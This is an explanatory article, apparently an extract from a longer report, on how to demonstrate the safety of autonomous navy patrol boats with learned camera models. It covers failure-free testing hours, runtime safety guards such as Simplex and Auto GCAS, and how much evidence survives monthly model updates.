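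Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a real command and control system. At the 40th failure, the total test time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. At the 130th, it was 70 times. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause the most failures first, leaving those that rarely cause any. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

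In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends growth curves for less extreme purposes. Testers can plot major and minor failures, losses of control or incorrect decisions over time, then estimate when a system will be good enough or see that it is falling behind. The department warns that an unsuitable curve or badly estimated parameters can make the predictions unreliable, and that most of these models "do not account for environmental changes".

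Suppose the patrol boats have eight near misses per 1,000 hours in April and four in August. A curve that halves every four months predicts two in December. But the rate may have fallen mainly because spring fog gave way to clear summer evenings, and it could be back at eight by December. Plotting near misses per encounter, with a separate curve for each type of weather, would reduce this problem, though the curve for night fog would be based on only one or two encounters a month.

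Most reliability growth models assume that each fix works and breaks nothing else, or that occasional setbacks average out. Littlewood and Strigini already considered this unsafe for ordinary critical software, because there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. The assumption is harder to justify for retraining, which can change every parameter in the learned model, than for a one-line correction that usually leaves the rest of the program unchanged.

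Zhao and colleagues therefore reject safety claims based only on extending a trend in "disengagements", the occasions when a human driver takes over from a self-driving car, though they consider such forecasts useful for planning. For example, a navy could reasonably use a growth curve to decide when to book a test range, but not to conclude that the boats are safe.

### What the calculations assume

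Safety engineers use the term "proven in use" for the argument that software is reliable because it has run without failing. The argument appears in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter, gives the example of claiming a mean of 100,000 hours between failures at 99 per cent confidence, which takes nearly 500,000 hours of operation without a failure. The software must stay exactly the same throughout, the conditions must match those of future use, and someone must notice every failure. The chapter concludes that these requirements rule out the standard's method for most software.

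The patrol boats break the first condition with every monthly release.

Unnoticed failures weaken the result proportionately. If the navy records only half of the dangerous failures, 30,000 hours without a recorded failure rule out only rates above one per 5,000 hours, which is twice the limit.

The detail recorded about each failure also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can either let a car continue or intervene. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, two by intervening needlessly and two by failing to intervene. A crude log would show four failures but not which kind each was. They found that even assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A patrol-boat log that counted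 "errors" without separating missed kayaks from needless swerves would have the same weakness.

Zhao and colleagues also point out that the worst prior for one question, such as whether the failure rate is below a limit, may not be the worst for another, such as how many failures to expect next year. An assessor who reuses the first prior for the second question may think the answer is cautious when it is too optimistic.

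The condition about matching use is the hardest to meet. An operational profile describes how often each kind of situation occurs in real use, and the failure rate depends on it as much as on the model. Suppose the boats complete 30,000 hours without a failure, and only 30 of their 1,500 encounters, or 2 per cent, take place in night fog. Thirty successes are consistent with a miss rate of up to 9.5 per cent in those conditions. If the navy then moves the boats to a coast where night fog accounts for 10 per cent of encounters, they will have 50 such encounters in 10,000 hours. They could miss almost five of the craft, which is nearly five times the limit, despite having run for eighteen months without a failure.

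The profile can be wrong even if the boats stay where they are. An eighteen-month test that starts in April covers two summers and only one winter, so it contains too little winter weather to represent a typical year.

### The Patriot friendly-fire deaths

The US Army's Patriot missile system shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles from the ground. It was not a learning system in 2003, but its use in the Iraq war that year shows how a mismatch between preparation and use can kill people. According to FlightGlobal, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado on 22 March, killing both crew. On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. In another incident, a Patriot system targeted an American F-16, which fired on the battery's radar.

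An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that Patriot tactical control officers had spent 12 years training to focus primarily on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track all the aircraft around them had "atrophied". In Iraq, however, they had to pick out a few missiles while friendly aircraft flew an intensive air campaign overhead.

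The system did well at the task its crews had practised. Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and a task force of the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, called their performance a "substantial success", as Fox News reported. But successful missile intercepts provide little evidence of how often a battery will mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. To estimate that rate, testers would have needed many hours of operation among friendly aircraft, with the same crews and settings as in war.

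The mismatch was one of several causes. According to SpaceNews, the task force also found that the systems had too much autonomy, that equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, and that batteries could not combine their own radar data with data from other sensors. The identification problem was already known; Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the task force as calling the deficiency "not exactly a surprise". More realistic testing might have shown how dangerous the problem was in a crowded sky, but testing alone would not have fixed it.

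### Why military fleets cannot copy Waymo

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has far more operating experience than any small military fleet could collect. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo. If they averaged 20 miles an hour, they drove for about 13.6 million hours. Ten patrol boats would take almost 700 years to operate for as many hours.

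Waymo has driven enough to measure events that a small fleet might never experience. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 per cent. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95 per cent, or 55 fewer than human drivers would be expected to have, which implies that Waymo had about three. If such events were equally rare for the patrol boats, ten boats would need centuries to record three.

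Waymo's total mileage is now close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but this does not complete RAND's test, which requires a single unchanged version and no deaths. Companies normally update their cars during road testing. Waymo relies mainly on rates of injuries and airbag deployments, which can be estimated sooner because these events are much more common than deaths.

The navy would also find it harder than Waymo to choose a standard of comparison. Waymo can use police crash records for human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for the streets where its cars drive most. It acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, partly because people do not report every crash. There may be no similar record of how often crewed patrol boats nearly hit kayaks, and there is none for a war that has not happened.

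Even for Waymo, the comparison with human drivers depends heavily on location. Its benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). But in Austin, Texas, Waymo's rate was higher than human drivers' (Benzinga, *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*, 2026). Waymo's own figures up to June 2026 show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Austin. The two Austin results do not necessarily conflict, because they cover different periods and kinds of crash.

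Waymo has driven 21 million miles in Austin, enough to analyse that city's data separately. If the navy's whole patrol fleet failed at the highest rate the navy allows, it would have two dangerous failures a year, too few to show whether one harbour is more dangerous than another.

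## Can a simpler verified safeguard reduce what the model must prove?

The navy could accept a lower success rate from the model if each boat had a second way to avoid a collision. On its own, the model has to succeed in 499 encounters out of 500, or 99.8 per cent. Suppose the navy adds a guard, a simple program that stops the boat when a collision is close, and the guard works in 95 per cent of the encounters where the model fails. The model could then fail in 20 encounters out of 500, because the guard would prevent a collision in 19 of them. The model's required success rate would fall to 96 per cent.

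That is much easier to demonstrate. The navy would need about 91 encounters without a model failure and 72 without a guard failure, compared with some 1,500 for the model alone. Each result would then hold at 97.5 per cent confidence, so both would hold together with at least 95 per cent confidence. At ten approaches a night, the trials would take 17 nights instead of 150.

Engineers call this kind of design run-time assurance. Unlike monitors that only record events, it can override the model. The reduction in what must be proved about the model depends entirely on the 95 per cent figure, which in turn depends on what the guard can detect and whether stopping is safe.

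### The Simplex architecture

The classic design is the Simplex architecture. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a way to upgrade control software while it is running, even if the new software contains errors. Factories and armed forces were keeping outdated programs because a faulty upgrade could do so much damage. Running copies of a program on several computers and taking a majority vote did not solve the problem. Upgrading a minority of the computers had no effect because the others outvoted them, and if engineers upgraded the majority, a bug in the new version made the whole system fail.

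Simplex instead combines programs that behave differently but meet the same safety requirements. Sha and colleagues compare this to an airliner's oxygen masks, which differ from its pressurised air supply but also keep passengers alive. On a patrol boat, the design would have four parts.

| Part | On the patrol boat | What the navy must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Primary controller | The camera model and the steering program | Nothing, as far as the guard is concerned |
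| Monitor | Software that uses radar to measure the distance to any craft ahead | It measures the distance accurately enough |
| Backup controller | A program that brings the boat to a stop | It stops the boat within a known distance |
| Switching rule | Code that passes on the primary controller's commands or hands over to the backup | It switches while the boat can still stop |

The last three parts make up the guard. A later paper by Sha illustrates the principle with sorting. A fast but unproven program sorts a list, and a simple check examines the result. If the list is wrong, a slow but proven program sorts it again, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

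A boat is harder to protect than a list because nobody can undo a collision and try again, so the guard has to act before one happens.

### When the guard must act

A boat that has not hit anything may already be unable to avoid a collision. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. They define a safe state as one from which the system can still avoid harm, so the guard has to switch while the system is still in such a state.

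Suppose a boat is travelling at 10 metres per second, or about 19 knots, and the backup slows it at 0.5 metres per second squared. It needs 10²/(2 × 0.5) = 100 metres to stop. If two seconds pass between the radar measurement and the start of braking, the boat covers another 20 metres. The guard must therefore act when the craft is at least 120 metres away, plus a margin for error. In general, the distance is

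*d* = *v*²/(2*a*) + *vt* + *m*,

where *v* is the speed, *a* the deceleration, *t* the delay and *m* the margin.

The margin has to cover the other craft's movement as well as sensing errors. Stopping takes 22 seconds including the delay, and a kayak paddling towards the boat at 1.5 metres per second covers 33 metres in that time. If the radar can also overstate the distance by 10 metres, the margin is 43 metres and the guard must act at 163 metres.

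Hobbs and colleagues describe a switching rule that tests each command before the boat follows it. The guard calculates where the command would put the boat one step later, and whether the backup could still stop the boat from there. It passes the command on if the backup could; otherwise the backup takes over at once, from a position that passed the same test a moment earlier. Designers can calculate the safe positions in advance or have the boat simulate the backup manoeuvre each time. Simulating it on board works better in changing surroundings, but the prediction becomes less reliable as the manoeuvre gets longer.

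The guard is much more intrusive at high speed. At 30 knots, a boat travels 31 metres during the delay and needs another 238 metres to brake, a total of 269 metres before any margin. The steering program needs only 200 metres to turn clear, so the guard would interrupt some turns that would have succeeded. The model would have 15 seconds, instead of 19, to report a craft first seen at 500 metres. The designers could use a verified hard turn as the backup at high speed, but the monitor would also have to check that the water beside the boat was clear.

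They also have to decide when the guard gives back control. If it does so as soon as the boat has slowed enough, the primary controller may speed up again, and the boat will alternate between braking and surging. A "latched" guard keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as ten seconds with nothing ahead on radar. Another type of guard avoids abrupt switching by choosing the safe command closest to the one the primary controller issued.

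### Code isolation

A verified guard offers little protection if the model's software can interfere with it. Code isolation separates safety-critical software from the rest, so that a failure or security breach in one part does not spread. In its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense also recommends developing the critical and noncritical parts on separate platforms.

The patrol boats' guard could run on its own computer, with its own radar connection and final control of the throttle. The model's software then could not overwrite the guard's stopping distances, even if it crashed, or delay the guard by using its processing time. At 10 metres per second, every half-second of delay adds 5 metres to the stopping distance. Where programs share a processor, Sha and colleagues rely on scheduling rules that guarantee each task meets its deadline as long as the total load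 stays below a limit.

The department expects isolation to save money on testing because changes to noncritical software need only limited tests. That would appeal to a navy with monthly releases. But running the boats' model on a separate computer does not make it noncritical, because people can still die if both the model and the guard miss a kayak. The navy can reduce its testing of the model only as far as the guard makes up for the model's failures.

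### QinetiQ's COMPACT

In a 2019 paper, Figueiredo and colleagues proposed COMPACT ("Configurable Operating Model Policy Automation Control of Tasks"), a broader guard for military autonomous systems. It applies preset rules to decide which functions, learned or conventional, a system may use and within what limits. The rules take account of airspace class, rules of engagement and mission phase. On a patrol boat, for example, one rule might let the model steer in open water but require a fixed route at 5 knots in harbour.

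COMPACT always produces the same result from the same inputs, and the QinetiQ engineers argue that this determinism makes it possible to test, verify and certify. If an authority accredited the guard, the learned functions might not need equally rigorous tests. But Figueiredo and colleagues described COMPACT as a research product that was neither complete nor proven, and said it would not be sufficient on its own. They also wanted regular requalification, certifiable training data and, for autonomous systems, tests that borrow from the study of human behaviour.

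Deterministic rules make tests repeatable, but the rules can still be wrong. Because they are configurable, somebody also has to verify each new set, and 20 yes-or-no conditions can combine in more than a million ways. A more serious problem is that the rules depend on accurate inputs. A rule that forbids firing when a civilian craft is within 500 metres works only if something identifies civilian craft correctly. If a learned model does that, the navy has to test the model as rigorously as it would without the safeguard.

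### The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

The best evidence that a guard can work in service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US fighters. It prevents pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. The primary controller is the pilot, who may be unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target.

The system combines satellite positioning with a digital map of the terrain. On the F-16, its only recovery manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if this manoeuvre began immediately. When that path reaches a safety buffer above the terrain, the system takes control, and it hands it back once the aircraft will clear the ground.

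In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The F-16 dived from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

Unnecessary activations threatened the project because pilots could switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots do so. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions in their requirements. For instance, the system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery or choose smaller safety buffers for low flying.

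In a 1995 study to decide how late the system should act, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system's recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts within 1.5 seconds of the last moment at which it could still clear the ground, since an alert pilot would have pulled up by then.

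One series of test flights on an F-16 included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, but the two organisations may have counted at different times. The first pilot saved was in a steep strafing attack, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and the US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week.

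The laboratory also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of the crashes it was designed for, which account for three-quarters of F-16 fatalities. Confirming that percentage would require a count of the crashes the system failed to prevent, as well as the number of aircraft saved. Auto GCAS also has an easier task than the patrol boats in one important respect, because the ground is fixed and mapped, while the boats must avoid obstacles such as kayaks that appear on no map.

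Trials with learned components are closer to the boats' situation. In DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, software stopped a taxiing test aircraft when its camera feed was poor, and learned controllers have flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board. Neither has a service record comparable to Auto GCAS's.

### What the guard can detect

A guard can control completely unknown software if it has the exact position of everything around it. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory where people anywhere can submit programs to drive a group of small robots. The staff could not realistically verify each program, so a guard adjusts the commands just enough to prevent collisions. A motion-capture system tracks the robots in a 12-by-14-foot arena.

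At sea, the guard has to find the kayak before it can calculate when to stop. If it uses the same camera model as the steering program, both will miss the same kayak. Radar is better, but both radar and cameras have trouble detecting a low kayak among waves. The 95 per cent success rate assumed for the guard applies to encounters in which the model has already failed, and these probably include many of the hardest craft to detect. If the guard stops the boat in only half of those encounters, the model can fail in only two of every 500 encounters, and its required success rate rises from 96 to 99.6 per cent.

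Testers can measure the guard directly by replacing the model's commands with an instruction to hold course and sending the boat towards a remotely controlled kayak, so that every approach tests the guard. But a high success rate against bright dinghies on calm water would be little evidence of how well the guard handles the craft that the model misses.

Retraining can change which craft the model misses. Hobbs and colleagues say one advantage of run-time assurance is that engineers do not have to repeat the safety verification when the primary controller changes. That is true of the braking calculation, which does not depend on the model, but the 95 per cent figure could change because a new release might miss more of the low kayaks that radar also misses. The navy could protect against this by requiring the guard to reach 95 per cent separately in each difficult condition, for example with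 72 successful approaches to low kayaks in night fog and another 72 in high waves.

The guard's own sensors can also fail. Auto GCAS checks its supporting subsystems for failures because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. If it finds a fault, it does not intervene, and the pilot flies on without it. An uncrewed boat has no pilot on board, so its guard would need another response to a failed radar, such as slowing to 5 knots and alerting a remote operator.

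### When stopping is dangerous

Run-time assurance requires a safe state that the backup can reach and maintain. A car can usually stop, but an ordinary aeroplane cannot stop in flight, so designers may have it circle in clear airspace. A stopped boat is not always safe, because a tidal current of 1 metre per second would carry it 60 metres in a minute, perhaps onto rocks or into the path of a ferry. If the backup also has to hold the boat's position or steer it to shelter, it becomes more complex and harder to verify.

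Guards against different dangers can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area. A design that deals with the most urgent danger first can avoid the ground but cross the boundary. A single guard that considers both dangers might find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but such a guard would cost more and take longer to develop.

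In combat, a stopped boat is an easy target. An enemy who knew how the guard worked could halt the fleet by putting dinghies in front of it. The navy could let commanders reduce the margin or switch the guard off, as fighter pilots can with Auto GCAS. But with the guard off, the model would again have to succeed in 99.8 per cent of encounters to meet the original limit. A navy that expects to switch the guard off in war therefore cannot use it to justify a less reliable model for wartime, unless it accepts more collisions.

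A guard also adds parts that can fail or come under attack. Hobbs and colleagues advise against one if a simple controller can do the whole job, or if engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. The Department of Defense warns that defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time is a significant challenge when there are many variables. The distance formula for the boats has only a few variables, but wind, waves, cargo and weed on the hull all affect how quickly a boat stops.

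The navy must also show that the boats can complete their patrols, and a proof about stopping distances cannot help with that. A boat that stops for every wave crest will rarely hit a kayak, but it will not patrol much of the coast. If false alarms stop each boat for four minutes in every hour, the fleet loses about 1,300 of its 20,000 hours a year.

### What an activation tells assessors

The guard can activate even when the model has made no error. The model may have missed a kayak, but the steering program may instead have responded too late, or the kayak may have turned suddenly across the boat's path. If there was no craft at all, the guard was at fault. Assessors need a recording of each activation to tell these cases apart, and the requirements for Auto GCAS include one. Engineers can use such records long after a system enters service. In 2016 the squadron that had tested Auto GCAS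 was still testing fixes for problems found in the field, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Guard activations provide evidence much faster than accidents do. If the model fails in 4 per cent of the fleet's 1,000 encounters a year, the guard catches about 38 of the 40 failures, or three a month, and the other two are dangerous failures. If a new release caused nine activations in its first month, the navy should investigate, since an unchanged failure rate would produce nine or more in less than 1 per cent of months.

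Some of the guard's activations are as hard to score as a remote operator's interventions, because the guard ends the encounter before anyone can tell whether the model would have reported the kayak in time.

The guard's log can also be misleading because it doesn't record the craft the guard fails to detect. Each of the 38 successful stops is evidence that the guard works, but if it also missed a kayak, the log would still show no failures unless the boat hit the kayak or someone reported a close call. A month without activations could mean that the model found every craft, or that the model and the guard missed the same ones. Only trials with tracked craft would show which.

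## What earlier evidence still counts after the model is updated?

Every monthly update restarts the count of failure-free hours. The ten boats together run each release for about 1,667 hours. By the 3/*T* rule, a month without a dangerous failure rules out only rates above 1.8 per 1,000 hours. The navy's limit is 0.1 per 1,000 hours, so each release would need about 18 times as many failure-free hours to show that it meets the limit.

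The navy can validly add the months together only if each new release is no worse than the ones before it. Eighteen releases without a dangerous failure add up to the 30,000 hours the navy needs, but that total describes their average. Suppose the first seventeen never fail and the last fails 18 times as often as the navy allows. The fleet would still have a 5 per cent chance of a clean record, the same as if every release had run exactly at the allowed failure rate. The nineteenth release, which the navy must now decide about, has not run at all.

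### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Some regulators already accept arguments of this kind. US rules give a new medical device a simpler route to approval if it is "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and French railway law requires a change to leave the system at least as safe as before. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues worked out how much such an argument can support in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020). They extended conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the worst case consistent with assessors' beliefs, from one system to two.

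Their measure is the chance that a system fails on a single demand, meaning an occasion when it has to act. For the patrol boats, a demand is an encounter with a small craft on a collision course, and the limit is one failure in 500, or 0.2 per cent. The assessors supply three numbers: an upper bound *p* on the old system's failure probability, their doubt α that the old system meets that bound, and their confidence *c* that the new system is no worse than the old one. Before the new system has run, its expected failure probability in the worst case is

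1 − (*c* − α)(1 − *p*),

provided that *c* is larger than α.

With *p* = 0.1 per cent, α = 1 per cent and *c* = 90 per cent, the worst-case figure is 11 per cent. It is this high because the assessors' beliefs guarantee only an 89 per cent chance that the new system meets the bound, and the worst case assigns the remaining 11 per cent to a system that always fails. Running without failures soon rules out such a system. If a new release of the boats' model got through its first month's 83 encounters without a failure, the worst-case figure would fall to about 0.15 per cent, which is within the limit.

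This could solve the problem of monthly updates only if the assessors had evidence for their strong belief about the old release. To be 99 per cent confident that a release fails at most once in 1,000 encounters, the navy would need about 4,600 encounters without a failure, which would take more than four and a half years on that one release. The result is also a weaker kind of claim than a 95 per cent confidence limit, because it averages over the assessors' uncertainty.

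The worst-case figure can never fall below *p*, however long the new system runs without failing, because even assessors who are certain that the new system is no worse than the old one have not ruled out that both are exactly at the bound. Littlewood and colleagues found that the figure can keep improving if the assessors can also say how likely the old system is to be much better than the bound, or even free of faults. Assessors may be able to do this for a simple nuclear shutdown system, but not for a camera model that missed 60 of 3,000 craft.

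The confidence *c* is just as hard to justify. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had put a number on it. For an ordinary bug fix they suggest 50 per cent as a cautious value, because fixes help more often than they harm. In the example above, that would give 0.44 per cent after the same clean month, more than twice the limit. Doubts also add up over a series of updates. If the assessors have 1 per cent doubt about each of twelve updates, they can be at least 88 per cent confident that the last release is no worse than the one they started with. With 10 per cent doubt about each, the total exceeds 100 per cent, so adding the doubts gives no minimum level of confidence.

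Littlewood and colleagues show that it is optimistic to use the old release's probability distribution as the prior for the new one, even when the assessor is sure that the new release is better. In one of their examples, the old system fails about once in 1,000 demands on average, and the new one then handles 10,000 demands without a failure. Reusing the old distribution gives a failure rate of about one in 12,000 demands, but the worst case consistent with "no worse" is about one in 7,200. The gap arises because a replacement can be better than a very unreliable system and still be unreliable. If the old system might fail once in 100 demands, an equally bad replacement would almost certainly fail during the test. A replacement that fails once in 5,000 demands is also an improvement, and it has a 14 per cent chance of passing.

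### How many hours an old release is worth

IEC 61508 avoids these difficulties by counting past operation only if the system and its conditions are identical. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) consider it reasonable to object that this is too strict, since a small change makes earlier experience less relevant but not worthless. Dstl part-funded their work through a project on underwater vehicles with learned components.

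Their formulas can show how much an old release's hours count as evidence for a new release on the patrol boats. Assessors who were 90 per cent confident that a release failed at most once in 100,000 hours needed about 8,300 failure-free hours to reach 95 per cent confidence that it met the navy's limit. Suppose they now have that 90 per cent confidence in each of the old and new releases, and are 95 per cent confident that the new one is no worse than the old one.

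| Clean hours on the old release | Clean hours needed on the new release |
|---|---|
| 20 (one encounter) | 8,900 |
| 1,667 (one month) | 8,200 |
| 10,000 | 5,800 |
| 22,000 | 4,850 |
| 100,000 | 12,300 |

Running the old release for one month barely reduces the running time required of the new one. In the best case, the requirement falls by about 40 per cent to three months, but only after the old release has run for thirteen months. If the assessors are only 80 per cent confident in the improvement, which is less than their confidence that each release meets its goal, the old release's hours do not reduce the requirement at all.

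The results in the first and last rows are worse than with no old release, which seems absurd. In the first row, the worst case includes a 5 per cent chance that the old release is hopeless and the new one good. A single clean encounter rules out a hopeless old release, so the assessors lose some of the belief that favoured the new one. In the last row, the old release has proved so good that the worst case is a new release that just misses the limit. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience rarely supports such a belief. The assessors need to look for evidence that excludes it, because nothing they have stated does. Salako and colleagues also warn against choosing whichever form of the improvement claim gives the best result.

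Hours from earlier releases are therefore not enough to support monthly updates. The navy also needs direct evidence of how the new model differs from the old one.

### Newly broken detections

Testers can get that evidence by running both models on the same images. Suppose last month's model found 2,940 of the 3,000 craft in the independent test set, and the new one finds 2,955. The detection rate has risen from 98.0 to 98.5 per cent.

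| | New model detects | New model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old model detects | 2,915 | 25 |
| Old model misses | 40 | 20 |

The update fixed 40 misses and broke 25 detections. The 2,935 craft that both models found or both missed say nothing about which model is better, so McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results, uses only the other 65:

*z* = (40 − 25) / √(40 + 25) = 1.86.

If the update were equally likely to fix a miss or break a detection, a difference at least this large would occur about 6 per cent of the time, so the gain is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

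A safety assessor cares more about whether the model has become worse. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.03 percentage points to a gain of 1.03, so a large overall loss is unlikely. An assessor with no earlier opinion could be about 97 per cent confident that the new model is no worse on images like these. This is one of the few practical ways to estimate *c*, but the estimate applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test set.

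An update can raise the overall score and still cause a serious loss in one condition. Suppose ten of the 25 broken detections are among the 60 craft in night fog, where the update fixed nothing. Detection in night fog would fall from 54 craft to 44, or from 90 to 73 per cent. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, all ten changes would go the same way only 0.2 per cent of the time. If a craft missed in one image is missed throughout the approach, the boats would now have 2.7 dangerous failures in night fog per 10,000 hours.

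Adding a guard to a boat carries less of this risk. If the guard only ever prevents collisions, the new boat's failures are a subset of the old boat's, and Salako and colleagues accept very high confidence that such a change is for the better. Retraining doesn't justify the same confidence, because the old model detected the 25 craft that the new one misses. These new failures can also surprise people, since a remote operator who has learned that the boats always detect yellow kayaks may not be watching when a new release misses one.

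Some breaks are due to chance in training, since two runs on identical data can miss different craft. To find out how many, developers can retrain on last month's data and compare the result with last month's model. If those two models also disagree on 60 craft, most of the 65 changes are probably due to chance. Developers can reduce breaks by starting training from last month's parameters, or by adding a penalty to the objective function for each example that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The penalty may also prevent some improvements.

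The navy should decide before the test how many breaks it will accept. A rule that allowed none would block almost every update. A separate limit for each dangerous condition is more useful, but it requires enough examples of each condition. With only 60 craft in night fog, the smallest statistically significant loss is six breaks with no fixes, a drop of 10 percentage points.

### Which tests to repeat

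When engineers change ordinary software, they trace which other parts depend on the change and retest those parts, a process called change-impact analysis. *Addressing Components' Evolvement and Execution Behavior to Measure Component-Based Software Reliability* (2007) applies this idea to programs assembled from components. It treats reliability as a sum over the paths a program can take through its components. After an upgrade, engineers remeasure only the paths that use the changed component.

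The method works for the boat as a whole but not inside a neural network, because retraining can change every parameter and every image passes through the same network.

| Change | Earlier results that still apply | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The steering program waits for two reports instead of three | Image tests of the model | Simulated and live approaches, including a count of needless swerves |
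| Developers retrain the camera model | Tests of braking, turning and radar | Image tests, matched simulator runs, and guard trials with the kinds of craft the new model misses |
| Technicians fit a new type of camera | Tests of braking, turning and radar | Image tests with the new camera, and calibration of the monitors |
| The boats move to another coast | Results for each separate condition | The estimate of how common each condition is, and tests in any new ones |

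In its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense likewise recommends breaking the mission and the system into parts and testing repeatedly, so that evidence builds up.

Developers can design the software so that more of the earlier evidence still counts after an update. Suppose they keep the existing model unchanged and train a separate one for fog, which takes over only when an instrument measures visibility below 800 metres. In clear weather, the boats would run the same model as before, so all the earlier results for it would still apply. The navy would have to test the fog model, the instrument and the switch between the two models, and it would have two models to maintain.

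In the last row of the table, the environment changes but the software does not. Littlewood and colleagues note that their mathematics also covers this case, if they replace confidence that the new system is no worse with confidence that the new environment is no more demanding. They cite the Ariane 5 rocket. Its engineers reused an inertial platform from Ariane 4, wrongly believing that the new rocket would be no harder on it, and the first flight in 1996 ended in an explosion.

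### Using the same test set every month

A test set loses value as developers learn from it. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 provides for repeating training, verification and validation until the model reaches the required performance. If testers score every attempt on the same images, a model that falls short of the requirement can eventually pass by luck. Suppose the pass mark is 98.5 per cent and the developers submit 20 candidates, each of which would find 98.0 per cent of craft in the long run. On a test set of 3,000 craft, each candidate has about a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. If the candidates' errors are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes.

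The same thing happens more slowly over a year of monthly releases, even if the developers never see an image. They learn from each score which of their changes worked on that set, and they keep those changes.

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts and record all of them, including the failures. Testers can also report only a pass or a fail, which reveals much less than a score. Neither step works indefinitely, so the set also needs new images. The department asks that requirements and test plans define how the independent set will grow. The navy might add 500 craft from recent trials each month and give the 500 oldest to the developers as training data, which would replace the whole set every six months.

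Changing the images would normally make scores from different months hard to compare, but the old model is frozen, so testers can run it on the new images too. The comparison is fair because the new images show craft that neither set of developers could have used.

Testers should keep a separate list of known failures, such as the near miss in March between a boat and a grey kayak. Developers can see this list and should check every release against it. Passing every case shows that the old faults have not come back, but it does not measure the failure rate at sea.

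### Updating a proof

Retraining invalidates a formal proof about a neural network, but incremental verification uses the old proof to shorten the new one. Verifiers often split a problem into thousands of cases and spend much of their time finding a split that works. Starting from the old proof's split can save that time. The new proof is as strong as one made from scratch, because the verifier still checks every case.

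Another approach is to prove that the new network stays close to the old one. Suppose the boats use a small network to choose a turn, and last month's proof showed that whenever a craft is dead ahead and within 250 metres, the network scores "turn" at least 0.3 higher than "hold course". If a verifier proves that no score in that region has moved by more than 0.1, the gap is still at least 0.1 and the boat will still turn. If the scores could have moved by as much as 0.2, the gap might have disappeared, and the navy would need a full proof for the new network.

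The shortcut works best when developers make small adjustments to the previous version's parameters. If they retrain the network from random starting values, its parameters may differ too much for the shortcut to work, even if it behaves much the same.

### Testing each release from scratch

If the boats carry a guard that works 95 per cent of the time, the navy may not need the old evidence, because the model then has to pass 91 staged approaches, which take about ten nights for each release. The guard also needs its own trials.

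Those ten nights would provide more information if most of them were difficult. Salako and colleagues explain when success in a deliberately stressful test supports a claim about normal service. The overall failure rate is the average of the failure rates for each type of encounter, weighted by how common each type is. If testers make the harder types more common than in service and leave each type otherwise unchanged, the failure rate in the test can only be higher. Night fog accounts for 2 per cent of the boats' encounters, so a trial with 30 per cent would overstate the failure rate, which is a safe error.

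The argument depends on knowing which conditions are hard, and retraining can change which ones are. If a new release handles fog well but struggles with low sun, a trial full of fog would be easier than an ordinary patrol. Testers should use the paired image results to choose the difficult conditions again for each release.

### Running the new model without control

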